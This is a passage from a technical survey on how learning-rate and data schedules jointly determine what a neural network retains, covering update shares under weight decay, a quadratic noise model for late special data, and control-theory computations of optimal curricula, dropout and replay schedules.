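| Part of the run | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero | Linear decay, almost no weight decay |
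|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 1% | 13% | 36% |
| Second fifth | 3% | 22% | 28% |
| Third fifth | 9% | 29% | 20% |
| Fourth fifth | 23% | 26% | 12% |
| Last fifth | 64% | 10% | 4% |
| Last tenth alone | 40% | 2.7% | 1% |

With linear decay, a step's share of the final weights peaks at $1-\sqrt{\tau}$, or about 55% of the way through training. With a cosine schedule that falls to zero, the last tenth of training would contribute only about 0.4% of the final weights, because the learning rate gets close to zero sooner.

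The right-hand column shows the limit as weight decay goes to zero, where old updates don't shrink and each step's share is proportional to its learning rate. When weight decay is on, it shrinks early updates as training continues, so summing the learning rate over a window, a common rough measure of dose, overstates the contribution of early training.

Learning-rate decay can reduce the noise that batch gradients leave in the final weights, because it averages over more updates. If the noise in every update were independent and equally strong, its variance in the final weights would be proportional to $\sum_i c_i^2$. In this example, linear decay reduces the sum to about 39% of its value at a constant rate.

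In Bergsma and colleagues' account, training needs large steps to move away from the random initial weights and small steps to average out noise. The initial weights' contribution to the final weights shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so noise is the main obstacle for a larger fraction of a longer run. The authors therefore expected decaying the learning rate to zero to help more in longer runs, and it did.

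The formula for the shares is limited because it treats the updates as fixed, although each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. An early example can therefore change every later gradient even after its own share has vanished, as the single replaced sequence did in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

### Predicting what the model retains

Each step's share of the final weights does not by itself predict the re-evaluation curve, which shows how well the final model fits each batch it trained on. In the placement runs of Bergsma and colleagues with linear decay to zero, the published settings give a timescale of about 0.1 and a share that peaks about 70% of the way through. The last tenth of the run accounts for only about 5% of the total, compared with 19% for the tenth that ends at the peak. Yet the last tenth had the lowest average re-evaluation loss and was the best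 place for the code-rich text.

They therefore added a correction for the fraction of training completed. On a scale where 1 means that the model fits a batch no better than a forgotten one, the prediction is

$$\hat R(\hat t)=1-c(\hat t)^{p}\,\hat t^{\,m}.$$

They fixed $p$ at 0.5, which made little difference, and fitted $m$. A larger $m$ discounts early training more heavily and moves the predicted minimum later. In the example with $\tau=0.2$ and linear decay, the minimum moves from 55% of the run to about 75% for $m=1$, 83% for $m=2$ and 91% for $m=5$.

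To predict a curve before training, they also need to know $m$ in advance. They found that it approximately follows

$$m=C\cdot(\text{tokens per weight})^{\mu_1}\cdot\tau^{\mu_2},$$

with constants fitted on models of 111 million weights. Applied to models of up to 3.3 billion weights, this gave predicted curves that correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98. The figure sounds more impressive than it is, because most of these curves are smooth and have a single dip. Even one fixed value of $m$ for all runs gave 0.84. The correlation also ignores the depth of the dip, so it supports the prediction of where data is best retained but not of how much a better placement would gain.

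The proposed reason for the correction is that old updates become less useful as well as smaller. An update reduces the loss on its batch from where the weights are at that moment. By the end of training, the weights have moved, and the same change may no longer help with that batch. Bergsma and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight and a quadratic loss. If the best value of the weight for batch $t$ is $w^*_t$ at the end of training and was $r_t w^*_t$ when the model trained on the batch, the final loss on the batch is

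$$\tfrac12 h_t\Big(\sum_{i\ne t}c_i x_i+(c_t\kappa_t r_t-1)\,w^*_t\Big)^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the curvature and $\kappa_t$ a positive factor from AdamW's rescaling. An early update can have a large share $c_t$ and still do harm if $r_t$ is negative. This sketch shows why a correction is needed, but the power $\hat t^{\,m}$ is an empirical fit that does not follow from it.

A comparison of two models with 3.9 billion weights gives more direct support. Both trained on the same data with the same settings, so their updates had the same shares. One started from random weights and the other from a model that had already been trained on 234 tokens per weight. The pretrained model's curve followed the shares closely throughout, while the randomly initialized model's curve followed them only near the end.

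A model therefore retains data from the start of a continuation more easily than data from the start of a whole run. This may be another reason why early mixing worked well in the continuation experiments with mathematics, while early blocks of code did poorly in Bergsma and colleagues' full-length runs.

A model can retain a batch well and still generalise poorly from it. In Bergsma and colleagues' continuation runs with mathematical text, the highest learning rate produced the best fit to the inserted batches but the worst loss on held-out mathematical text. They suspect that large steps led the model to memorise more.

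### Late data in published recipes

The shares help explain why practice problems in the last three or so steps did not improve the largest Llama 3 model. With a learning rate of at most $8\times10^{-7}$ and the usual weight decay of 0.1, three updates together have a share of less than $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Three average steps in a run of a million would have a share of $3\times10^{-6}$, more than ten times as much.

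This explanation is convincing because it does not depend on the fitted correction, which is close to 1 at the end of a run. But a model that already solved most such problems would also have had little to gain. Only a rerun with larger steps could show how much each cause contributed.

Bergsma and colleagues also compared their predictions with other training recipes. In 2024, Steven Feng and colleagues at NVIDIA had tried several starting points for a phase of better data, and found that using it for the last 40% of training worked best. The predicted curve is low over about the same stretch. For OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, the predicted dip is much narrower and coincides with the last 5.7% of training, where the developers put their best data. This is weaker evidence because the prediction matches the developers' choice rather than the result of a comparison.

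The same reasoning applies to the *Index SLM Technical Report*, in which curated data late in training helped only under a warmup-stable-decay schedule. If the decay was linear, the learning rate over the last tenth of the run averaged about five times what it did under the cosine schedule. When the data didn't change, the two schedules reached almost the same validation loss, so the benefit seems to come from combining late curated data with larger steps. Small steps would explain a smaller gain under cosine, but not the slight drop the developers saw.

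### A quadratic model with noise

The moving average describes how long an update lasts, whatever data it came from. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* adds a model in which special data teaches something that web text does not. It has three kinds of features:

- Shared features, such as general language patterns, which both kinds of data train equally.
- Pretraining-only features, which do not affect the loss on special data.
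- Special features, which only special data trains.

Each feature has one adjustable number, and $z_i$ is its distance from the correct value. For a special feature, training follows

$$dz_i=-\eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,a_i z_i\,dt+\eta(t)\sqrt{h\nu_i}\,dB_i.$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the share of special data in each batch, $a_i$ is the curvature of the loss, $\nu_i$ is the strength of the gradient noise and $h$ is the time between updates. The first term moves the feature towards its correct value. The second adds random movement through the process $B_i$, even when the batch contains only web text.

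Let

$$R(s)=\int_s^T\eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

be the amount of special data after time $s$, weighted by the learning rate. The expected final loss on special data then splits exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=A+\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_i a_i z_i(0)^2e^{-2a_iR(0)}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\tfrac h2\sum_i a_i\nu_i\int_0^T\eta(s)^2e^{-2a_iR(s)}\,ds}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The constant $A$ comes from the shared features and does not depend on when the special data arrives. The bias is the remaining initial error, and the variance is the remaining noise. Special data can remove only noise that entered before the data arrived.

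### When special data should arrive

At a constant learning rate, the model's best schedule puts all the special data last. If special data makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of training, then

$$\gamma^*(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<(1-\alpha)T\\ 1 & t\ge(1-\alpha)T.\end{cases}$$

Every schedule that uses all the special data has the same $R(0)$ and therefore the same bias. Putting that data last makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every moment, which minimises the variance. Suppose there is one special feature, 10% of the data is special, and training on it shrinks the initial error to 14% of its starting value. Mixing the special data in evenly then leaves about six times as much variance as saving it for the end.

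Much of this result depends on how the model treats noise. In the model, steps on pure web text disturb the special features as strongly as steps on special data do, although web text contains no information about them. If noise instead reached these features only through special examples, in proportion to their share, the integral in the variance would contain $\eta(s)^2\gamma(s)$ in place of $\eta(s)^2$. At a constant learning rate, the integral would then depend only on $R(0)$, so every placement would give the same loss. Real networks probably lie between these two cases, because web text also changes weights that a mathematical skill uses.

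If the learning rate falls, moving special data earlier has a benefit and a cost. The data gets larger steps, which reduces the bias and removes more of the noise from before it. But less special data remains to remove the noise that enters afterwards. For a rate that falls linearly over the whole run without reaching zero, the paper proves that saving all the special data for the end is not optimal if

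$$\eta\big((1-\alpha)T\big)<4^{-1/3}\,\eta_{\max}\approx0.63\,\eta_{\max}.$$

The developer should not wait to add the special data if the learning rate would by then be below 63% of its starting value. In the paper's language-model runs with decay throughout, the rate would by then have been about half its peak or less for all three amounts of mathematics. Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower loss each time, as this rule predicts.

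With further assumptions, the model gives the best schedule under such a decay. The run has to be long enough, and the special features have to include many that are slow to learn, with curvatures that follow a particular power law. The optimum then has three stages:

$$\gamma^*(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<t_1\\ C\,\eta(t)^{-2(b-1)/(b+1)} & t_1\le t<t_2\\ 1 & t\ge t_2.\end{cases}$$

The exponent $b$ lies between 1 and 3 and depends on how curvature and noise vary across features. Since $b>1$, the share of special data rises during the middle stage as the learning rate falls.

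For $b=2$, a learning rate that falls to a fifth of its initial value, and 25% special data, the formula gives a three-stage schedule in the limit of a very long run. The first 46% of training uses only web text. The special share then jumps to 23% and climbs to 38%, and the last 13% of training uses only special data. In numerical tests, the best schedule was still a single abrupt switch when the learning rate fell by 20% in total, but it had three stages when the rate fell by 50% or 80%.

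### When the learning rate should fall

Another theorem fixes the data schedule and asks when the decay should start. The run ends with a block of pure special data that lasts for $\alpha T$. The learning rate stays at its peak and then falls linearly over the last $W$ units of time to a fixed level above zero. For a small enough $\alpha$ and a long enough run, the best decay satisfies

$$0<W^*<\alpha T,$$

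so it begins after the special data has entered. Special features collect noise throughout pretraining, and large steps on special data remove it quickly. A decay at the very end then limits the noise from the last steps. The proof also assumes that old noise fades at least as fast in the shared features as in the special ones.

The language-model runs showed the same pattern, but the theorem does not strictly cover them, because mathematics made up 10% to 48% of the continuations, which is above the theorem's threshold. With an exponent of 1.5 for the special features, the threshold is about 2% of training when the learning rate falls to half its peak, and less than 0.5% when it falls to a tenth. The proof gives only a sufficient condition, so later decay may well be optimal above the threshold too.

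### Comparing the two accounts

Both accounts tie the effect of late data to the learning rate, but they have different mechanisms for forgetting. In the moving average, weight decay shrinks every old update, regardless of what the model learned from it. The quadratic model uses plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the initial error and the noise shrink over time. In both accounts, data in the last steps has little effect if the learning rate decays to zero. In the quadratic model, the benefit of a little more special data at time $t$ is proportional to $\eta(t)$, so it vanishes at the end of such a run, where the re-evaluation curve also rises again.

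The predicted re-evaluation curve and the quadratic model have different implications for whether to concentrate the special data. The curve ranks each position in the run without regard to what else the developer puts there, which favours a single block at the curve's lowest point. In the quadratic model, each further step on special data has less error left to correct, so returns diminish, which can favour a mixture.

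The continuation experiments cannot settle the question, because special data continued to the last step in every schedule tested. A block of only mathematics data that ended before the learning rate came close to zero might have done better than the mixtures.

Neither the quadratic model nor the moving average describes how features form, because the first has fixed features and curvatures from the start and the second has no features. In deep linear networks, by contrast, a feature grows slowly and then quickly, so the same data can have very different effects a short time apart. The two accounts therefore cannot explain why extra weight on repeated patterns delayed the formation of induction heads in one training window and sped it up in another.

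They also cannot explain why early data sometimes survives later training better than later data does. Once a model moves on to another task, AdamW shrinks the shares of all its earlier updates by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. In the quadratic model, training without special data adds the same amount of noise to the special features whatever the earlier schedule was, so the ranking of schedules doesn't change either. But in Feng and colleagues' one-pass experiment, fine-tuning on a new subject reversed the ranking.

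## Computing the best schedule with control theory

In the quadratic model, each feature changes independently, so researchers can derive the best data schedule by hand. This is rarely possible in a network that forms features as it learns. In some small networks, however, a few summary quantities determine the error, and known equations describe how they change. Researchers can then compute the best time course of an intervention instead of searching for it with many training runs.

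### The teacher-student model

In the teacher-student model, a fixed network called the teacher supplies the correct answers, and a second network, the student, trains on them. In the simplest case, both have one layer. The input $x$ consists of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is the sign of $w_*\cdot x$, where $w_*$ are the teacher's weights. If $w$ are the student's weights, two numbers describe its progress:

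$$M=\frac{w\cdot w_*}{N},\qquad Q=\frac{w\cdot w}{N}.$$

$M$ is the student's overlap with the true rule and $Q$ is the squared size of its weights. If the teacher's weights have squared size 1 on the same scale, the student misclassifies a share

$$\varepsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{M}{\sqrt Q}$$

of new examples. The fraction $M/\sqrt Q$ is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 14%, and 0.99 gives 4.5%. The individual weights affect the error only through these two numbers.

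If the student sees each example only once, every step changes $M$ and $Q$ by a small, partly random amount. For large $N$, the randomness averages out. With all the summary quantities in a vector $s$, and time $\alpha$ measured as the number of steps divided by $N$, training follows

$$\frac{ds}{d\alpha}=f\big(s(\alpha),u(\alpha)\big).$$

The control $u$ is whatever the experimenter can vary during training, such as the learning rate, the difficulty of the examples or the amount of dropout.

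### The optimality condition

Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, look for the control that gives the lowest error $\varepsilon$ at the final time $\alpha_F$. One of their methods uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s:

1. Guess a schedule and solve the training equations forwards.
2. Work backwards from the end to find how strongly the final error depends on each summary quantity at each moment. These sensitivities $p$ satisfy
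$$-\frac{dp}{d\alpha}=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\right)^{\!\top}p,\qquad p(\alpha_F)=\nabla\varepsilon\big(s(\alpha_F)\big).$$
3. At each moment, find the control that pushes the final error down fastest:
$$u^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_u\; p(\alpha)\cdot f\big(s(\alpha),u\big).$$
4. Move the schedule slightly towards $u^*$ and repeat until it stops changing, usually after a few hundred to a few thousand rounds.

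The best schedule must satisfy this condition, but a schedule that is only better than similar schedules can satisfy it too, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best one.

The backward step lets the method plan ahead, whereas a greedy method chooses whatever lowers the current error fastest. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) compared the two approaches for a linear classifier when only 40% of the examples could be labelled. The greedy schedule labelled a wide range of examples at first and reached the 40% limit before training ended. The schedule computed for the whole run was selective from the start and reached a lower final error.

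### Easy, hard, then easy again

To study curricula, Mignacco and Mori give the student inputs with a relevant half, which determines the label, and an irrelevant half. The variance $\Delta$ of the irrelevant half sets the difficulty. It is 0 for easy examples and 2 for hard ones, and every schedule contains equal numbers of both. The error at difficulty $\Delta$ is

$$\varepsilon(\Delta)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{M}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_1+\Delta Q_2)}},$$

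where $T$ is the squared size of the teacher's weights, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are those of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights. Suppose that the relevant weights have a cosine of 0.95 with the teacher and that $Q_2$ is a tenth of $Q_1$. The student then misclassifies 10% of easy examples and 17% of hard ones. To do well, it has to align its relevant weights and shrink its irrelevant ones.

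The best order depended on the other settings:

| Learning rate | Weight penalty | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Easy, hard, easy |
| Constant | Strong | Hard to easy |
| Optimised together with the order | Every strength tested | Easy to hard |

The equations suggest why the first schedule works. Easy examples contain nothing in the irrelevant half, so without a weight penalty only hard examples can shrink the irrelevant weights. They do this better once the student is partly aligned, which is a reason to begin with easy examples. Hard examples also disturb the alignment, which easy examples at the end can restore. A strong weight penalty shrinks the irrelevant weights anyway, making the first easy phase unnecessary.

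When Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate as well, the best rate rose briefly, fell gradually, and then dropped sharply as the hard examples arrived. The error was substantially lower than with any constant-rate schedule. As in the experiments with web text sorted by quality, the best order depended on the learning rate schedule. A low rate at the end helped here because the last examples were the noisiest, whereas with the web text it meant that the model learned too little from the best documents, which came last.

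Mignacco and Mori also tested the easy-hard-easy order on a small convolutional network. They placed each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images next to a black square (easy) or random noise (hard), and the network saw each pair once. Training on easy examples for the first 35% of the run, hard ones for the next 50% and easy ones for the last 15% gave a lower error than either easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy, averaged over 30 random initialisations. This is evidence that the result holds beyond the equations, although the task closely resembles the model. They kept the learning rate constant, so they did not test whether easy-to-hard works best once the rate is adjusted.

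### Delayed dropout and growing batches

In the dropout model, a student with two hidden units learns from a teacher with one, and the labels are noisy. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, the best schedule started with no dropout and then gradually increased the dropout rate. It reached a lower final error than any constant rate.

Early in training, both units quickly align with the teacher, and dropout would slow this down by giving each unit fewer updates. But two units that always train together pick up the same noise. If their noise is identical, it adds about twice as much variance to the summed output as independent noise would. Dropout sometimes trains one unit without the other, which reduces this shared noise. Dropout becomes worthwhile once the alignment has levelled off. With noisier labels, it should start sooner and become stronger.

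Mignacco and Mori report the size of the gains for denoising autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a clean input from a noisy one. In one experiment, they varied how many noisy copies of each clean input the network trained on at each step (batch augmentation). In the others, they varied the noise level. All the networks had two hidden units and a constant learning rate of 5.

| Control | Data | Length of run ($\alpha_F$) | Best schedule | Gain over a constant schedule |
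|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies, five on average | Two synthetic clusters | 1.2 | Grows throughout | Up to about 10% |
| Noise level | Two synthetic clusters | 0.8 | Usually falls, then rises | About 10–30% |
| Noise level | Handwritten 0s and 1s | 1.0 (784 images) | Rises, then falls | Up to about 40% |

The gains are relative to what the constant schedule achieved. If that schedule cut the error from 1.0 to 0.5, a 10% gain would mean a final error of 0.45.

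The result for noisy copies is the clearer evidence about timing, because both schedules used the same total number of copies. More copies make the gradient less noisy, so increasing their number late in training acts much like lowering the learning rate. Some of the gain might therefore disappear if the learning rate decayed during training.

The larger gains were relative to a baseline that held noise at the test level throughout training. A different constant level might also have beaten that baseline, so timing may account for only part of the improvement. The best noise schedule had opposite shapes on the synthetic data and the handwritten digits, so a schedule computed for one dataset may be a poor guide for another, even when the network is almost the same.

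### When to replay an old task

*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) applied the same method to forgetting. The student has two hidden units and learns from two teachers, one for each task. It first trains on task 1 until the loss is about $10^{-6}$, then has a limited time, $\alpha_F=25$, to learn task 2 without forgetting task 1. The control is the choice of which task to train on at each moment.

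The best schedule began with the new task alone and started replaying the old one roughly when the two tasks' losses became equal. Mixing the tasks at random from the start gave a higher average loss, even with the same total share of replay. Randomising the order only after the initial phase did almost no harm, so the result depended on when replay began and hardly at all on the exact order afterwards.

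This delay helps because the student already knows one task. When the student had to learn both tasks from scratch, the best schedule was only slightly better than random mixing.

Without replay, the average loss was highest when the tasks were moderately similar. With the best replay schedule, it was lowest there. Very different tasks share little, so learning the new one leaves less time for revision. Very similar tasks cause another problem, because the student is slow to learn which hidden unit belongs to which task. The time this takes is roughly

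$$\alpha_{\text{conv}}=\frac{3\pi}{\eta\,(\pi-6\arcsin(\gamma/2))},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the similarity of the tasks, from 0 to 1. With $\eta=1$, it is 4.2 for a similarity of 0.3 but 28 for a similarity of 0.9, longer than the whole second phase.

Mori and colleagues turned the result into a rule that needs no knowledge of the teachers. The network trains on the new task until the estimated errors on the two tasks match, then trains on a mix of both. They tested the rule on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 10,000 examples of the first task and 500 to 8,000 of the second. Leaving out replay worked best when there were few new examples, and mixing from the start came close to the best result when there were many. The rule adapted to both situations and did best overall.

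### Performance during training

The best schedule can change if performance during training counts as well as the final error. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, maximise

$$V=\int_0^T\delta^{\,t}\,\big[r\,P(t)-C(g(t))\big]\,dt,$$

where $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$, $g(t)$ is the learning effort and $C$ its cost. The constant $r$ sets the value of performance, and $\delta\le1$ gives later results less weight. Effort can mean a higher learning rate, for example, or more weight on one task. Most of their networks are linear, so they can compute the average course of training for any choice of effort.

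In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish three pairs of handwritten digits. The best schedule concentrated first on the easiest pair, 0 and 1, then on 7 and 1, and finally on 8 and 9. It never dropped any pair completely, possibly because the network would have forgotten it. Across the experiments, it was most effective to focus on easy parts of a task early in training, then put sustained effort into harder parts.

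This objective favours training on easy material early, because a quick improvement counts for the rest of the run. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same order would give the lowest final error.

Cui and colleagues also found that the best schedule depends on the objective. If the aim is to minimise the final error with a small or moderate number of labels, their classifier should request labels for examples at a middle distance from its decision boundary, because the closest examples produce very small updates and it usually classifies distant ones correctly. If the objective also penalises mistakes during training, it should request labels for the closest examples, which it is most likely to misclassify.

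### Does delayed dropout contradict early regularisation?

Delaying dropout seems to conflict with Golatkar and colleagues' finding that weight decay helped most during the first 50 to 75 epochs, but much of this conflict comes from differences between the two settings.

In the model, dropout prevents two units from sharing noise, and it can still do this late in training, whereas Golatkar and colleagues argue that early weight decay steers a deep network towards one of many regions. A student with two hidden units learning from a one-unit teacher has far fewer possible solutions, so the model might not show a lasting benefit of early regularisation even if large networks have one.

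The image classifiers also trained on the same images up to 200 times, so they could fit peculiarities of those images if training started without regularisation. The student never trains on an example twice, so it can overfit only the noise in the current examples. Finally, the learning rate fell during the weight-decay experiments, which weakened late weight decay. In the model the learning rate stays constant, so late dropout acts at full strength.

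Experiments with dropout itself allow a closer comparison with the theory. Liu, Xu and colleagues classify a network as overfitting if standard dropout improves its results on new data, and as underfitting if it does better without dropout. By this definition, the student with noisy labels is overfitting, and for such networks they also propose starting training without dropout. The *STLM Engineering Report* found that every dropout schedule helped an overfitting language model by a similar amount. A schedule that raised the rate linearly early in training did slightly better than the others, which agrees only weakly with the theory.

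The theory and the experiments still disagree about underfitting networks. Early dropout slightly improved small image classifiers, but all the schedules computed by Mignacco and Mori begin without dropout, so their model doesn't explain that gain. It also doesn't settle the question about weight decay, because they kept the weight penalty constant. The same method could compute a schedule for the weight penalty, which would allow a more direct comparison with the image experiments.

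### The gap to large language models

The equations assume that the network sees each training example only once, which suits language models better than image classifiers, since pretraining usually shows each text about once. They also assume networks with one or two layers, simple Gaussian data and plain stochastic gradient descent, none of which fits a typical large language model. Mignacco and Mori show that their framework can include a single layer of attention, but they do not compute a schedule for it.

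The number of summary quantities also grows quickly with the number of hidden units. The replay model needs 12, but a student with 1,000 hidden units would need about a million just for the overlaps between its own units. The theory also assumes that the number of units stays small while the input size grows. For text, there is no known teacher, so nobody can measure a language model's overlap with the true rule.

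A rule computed for one model can fail for a slightly more complex one. Cui and colleagues found that, for a linear classifier penalized for its mistakes during training, the greedy rule for requesting labels depends only on how close the output is to the decision boundary. In a network with two hidden units, the corresponding rule depended on the activity of both units. In the case they showed, the examples it selected barely overlapped with those that a simple threshold on the output would select.

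Rules based on measurable quantities are easier to transfer. A developer can estimate a language model's loss on old and new data, so they could test whether replay should begin when the two losses match. But some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, which means their losses are not directly comparable, and the developer would first have to decide what counts as a match. They would then keep the amount of replayed text fixed and vary only when replay begins.
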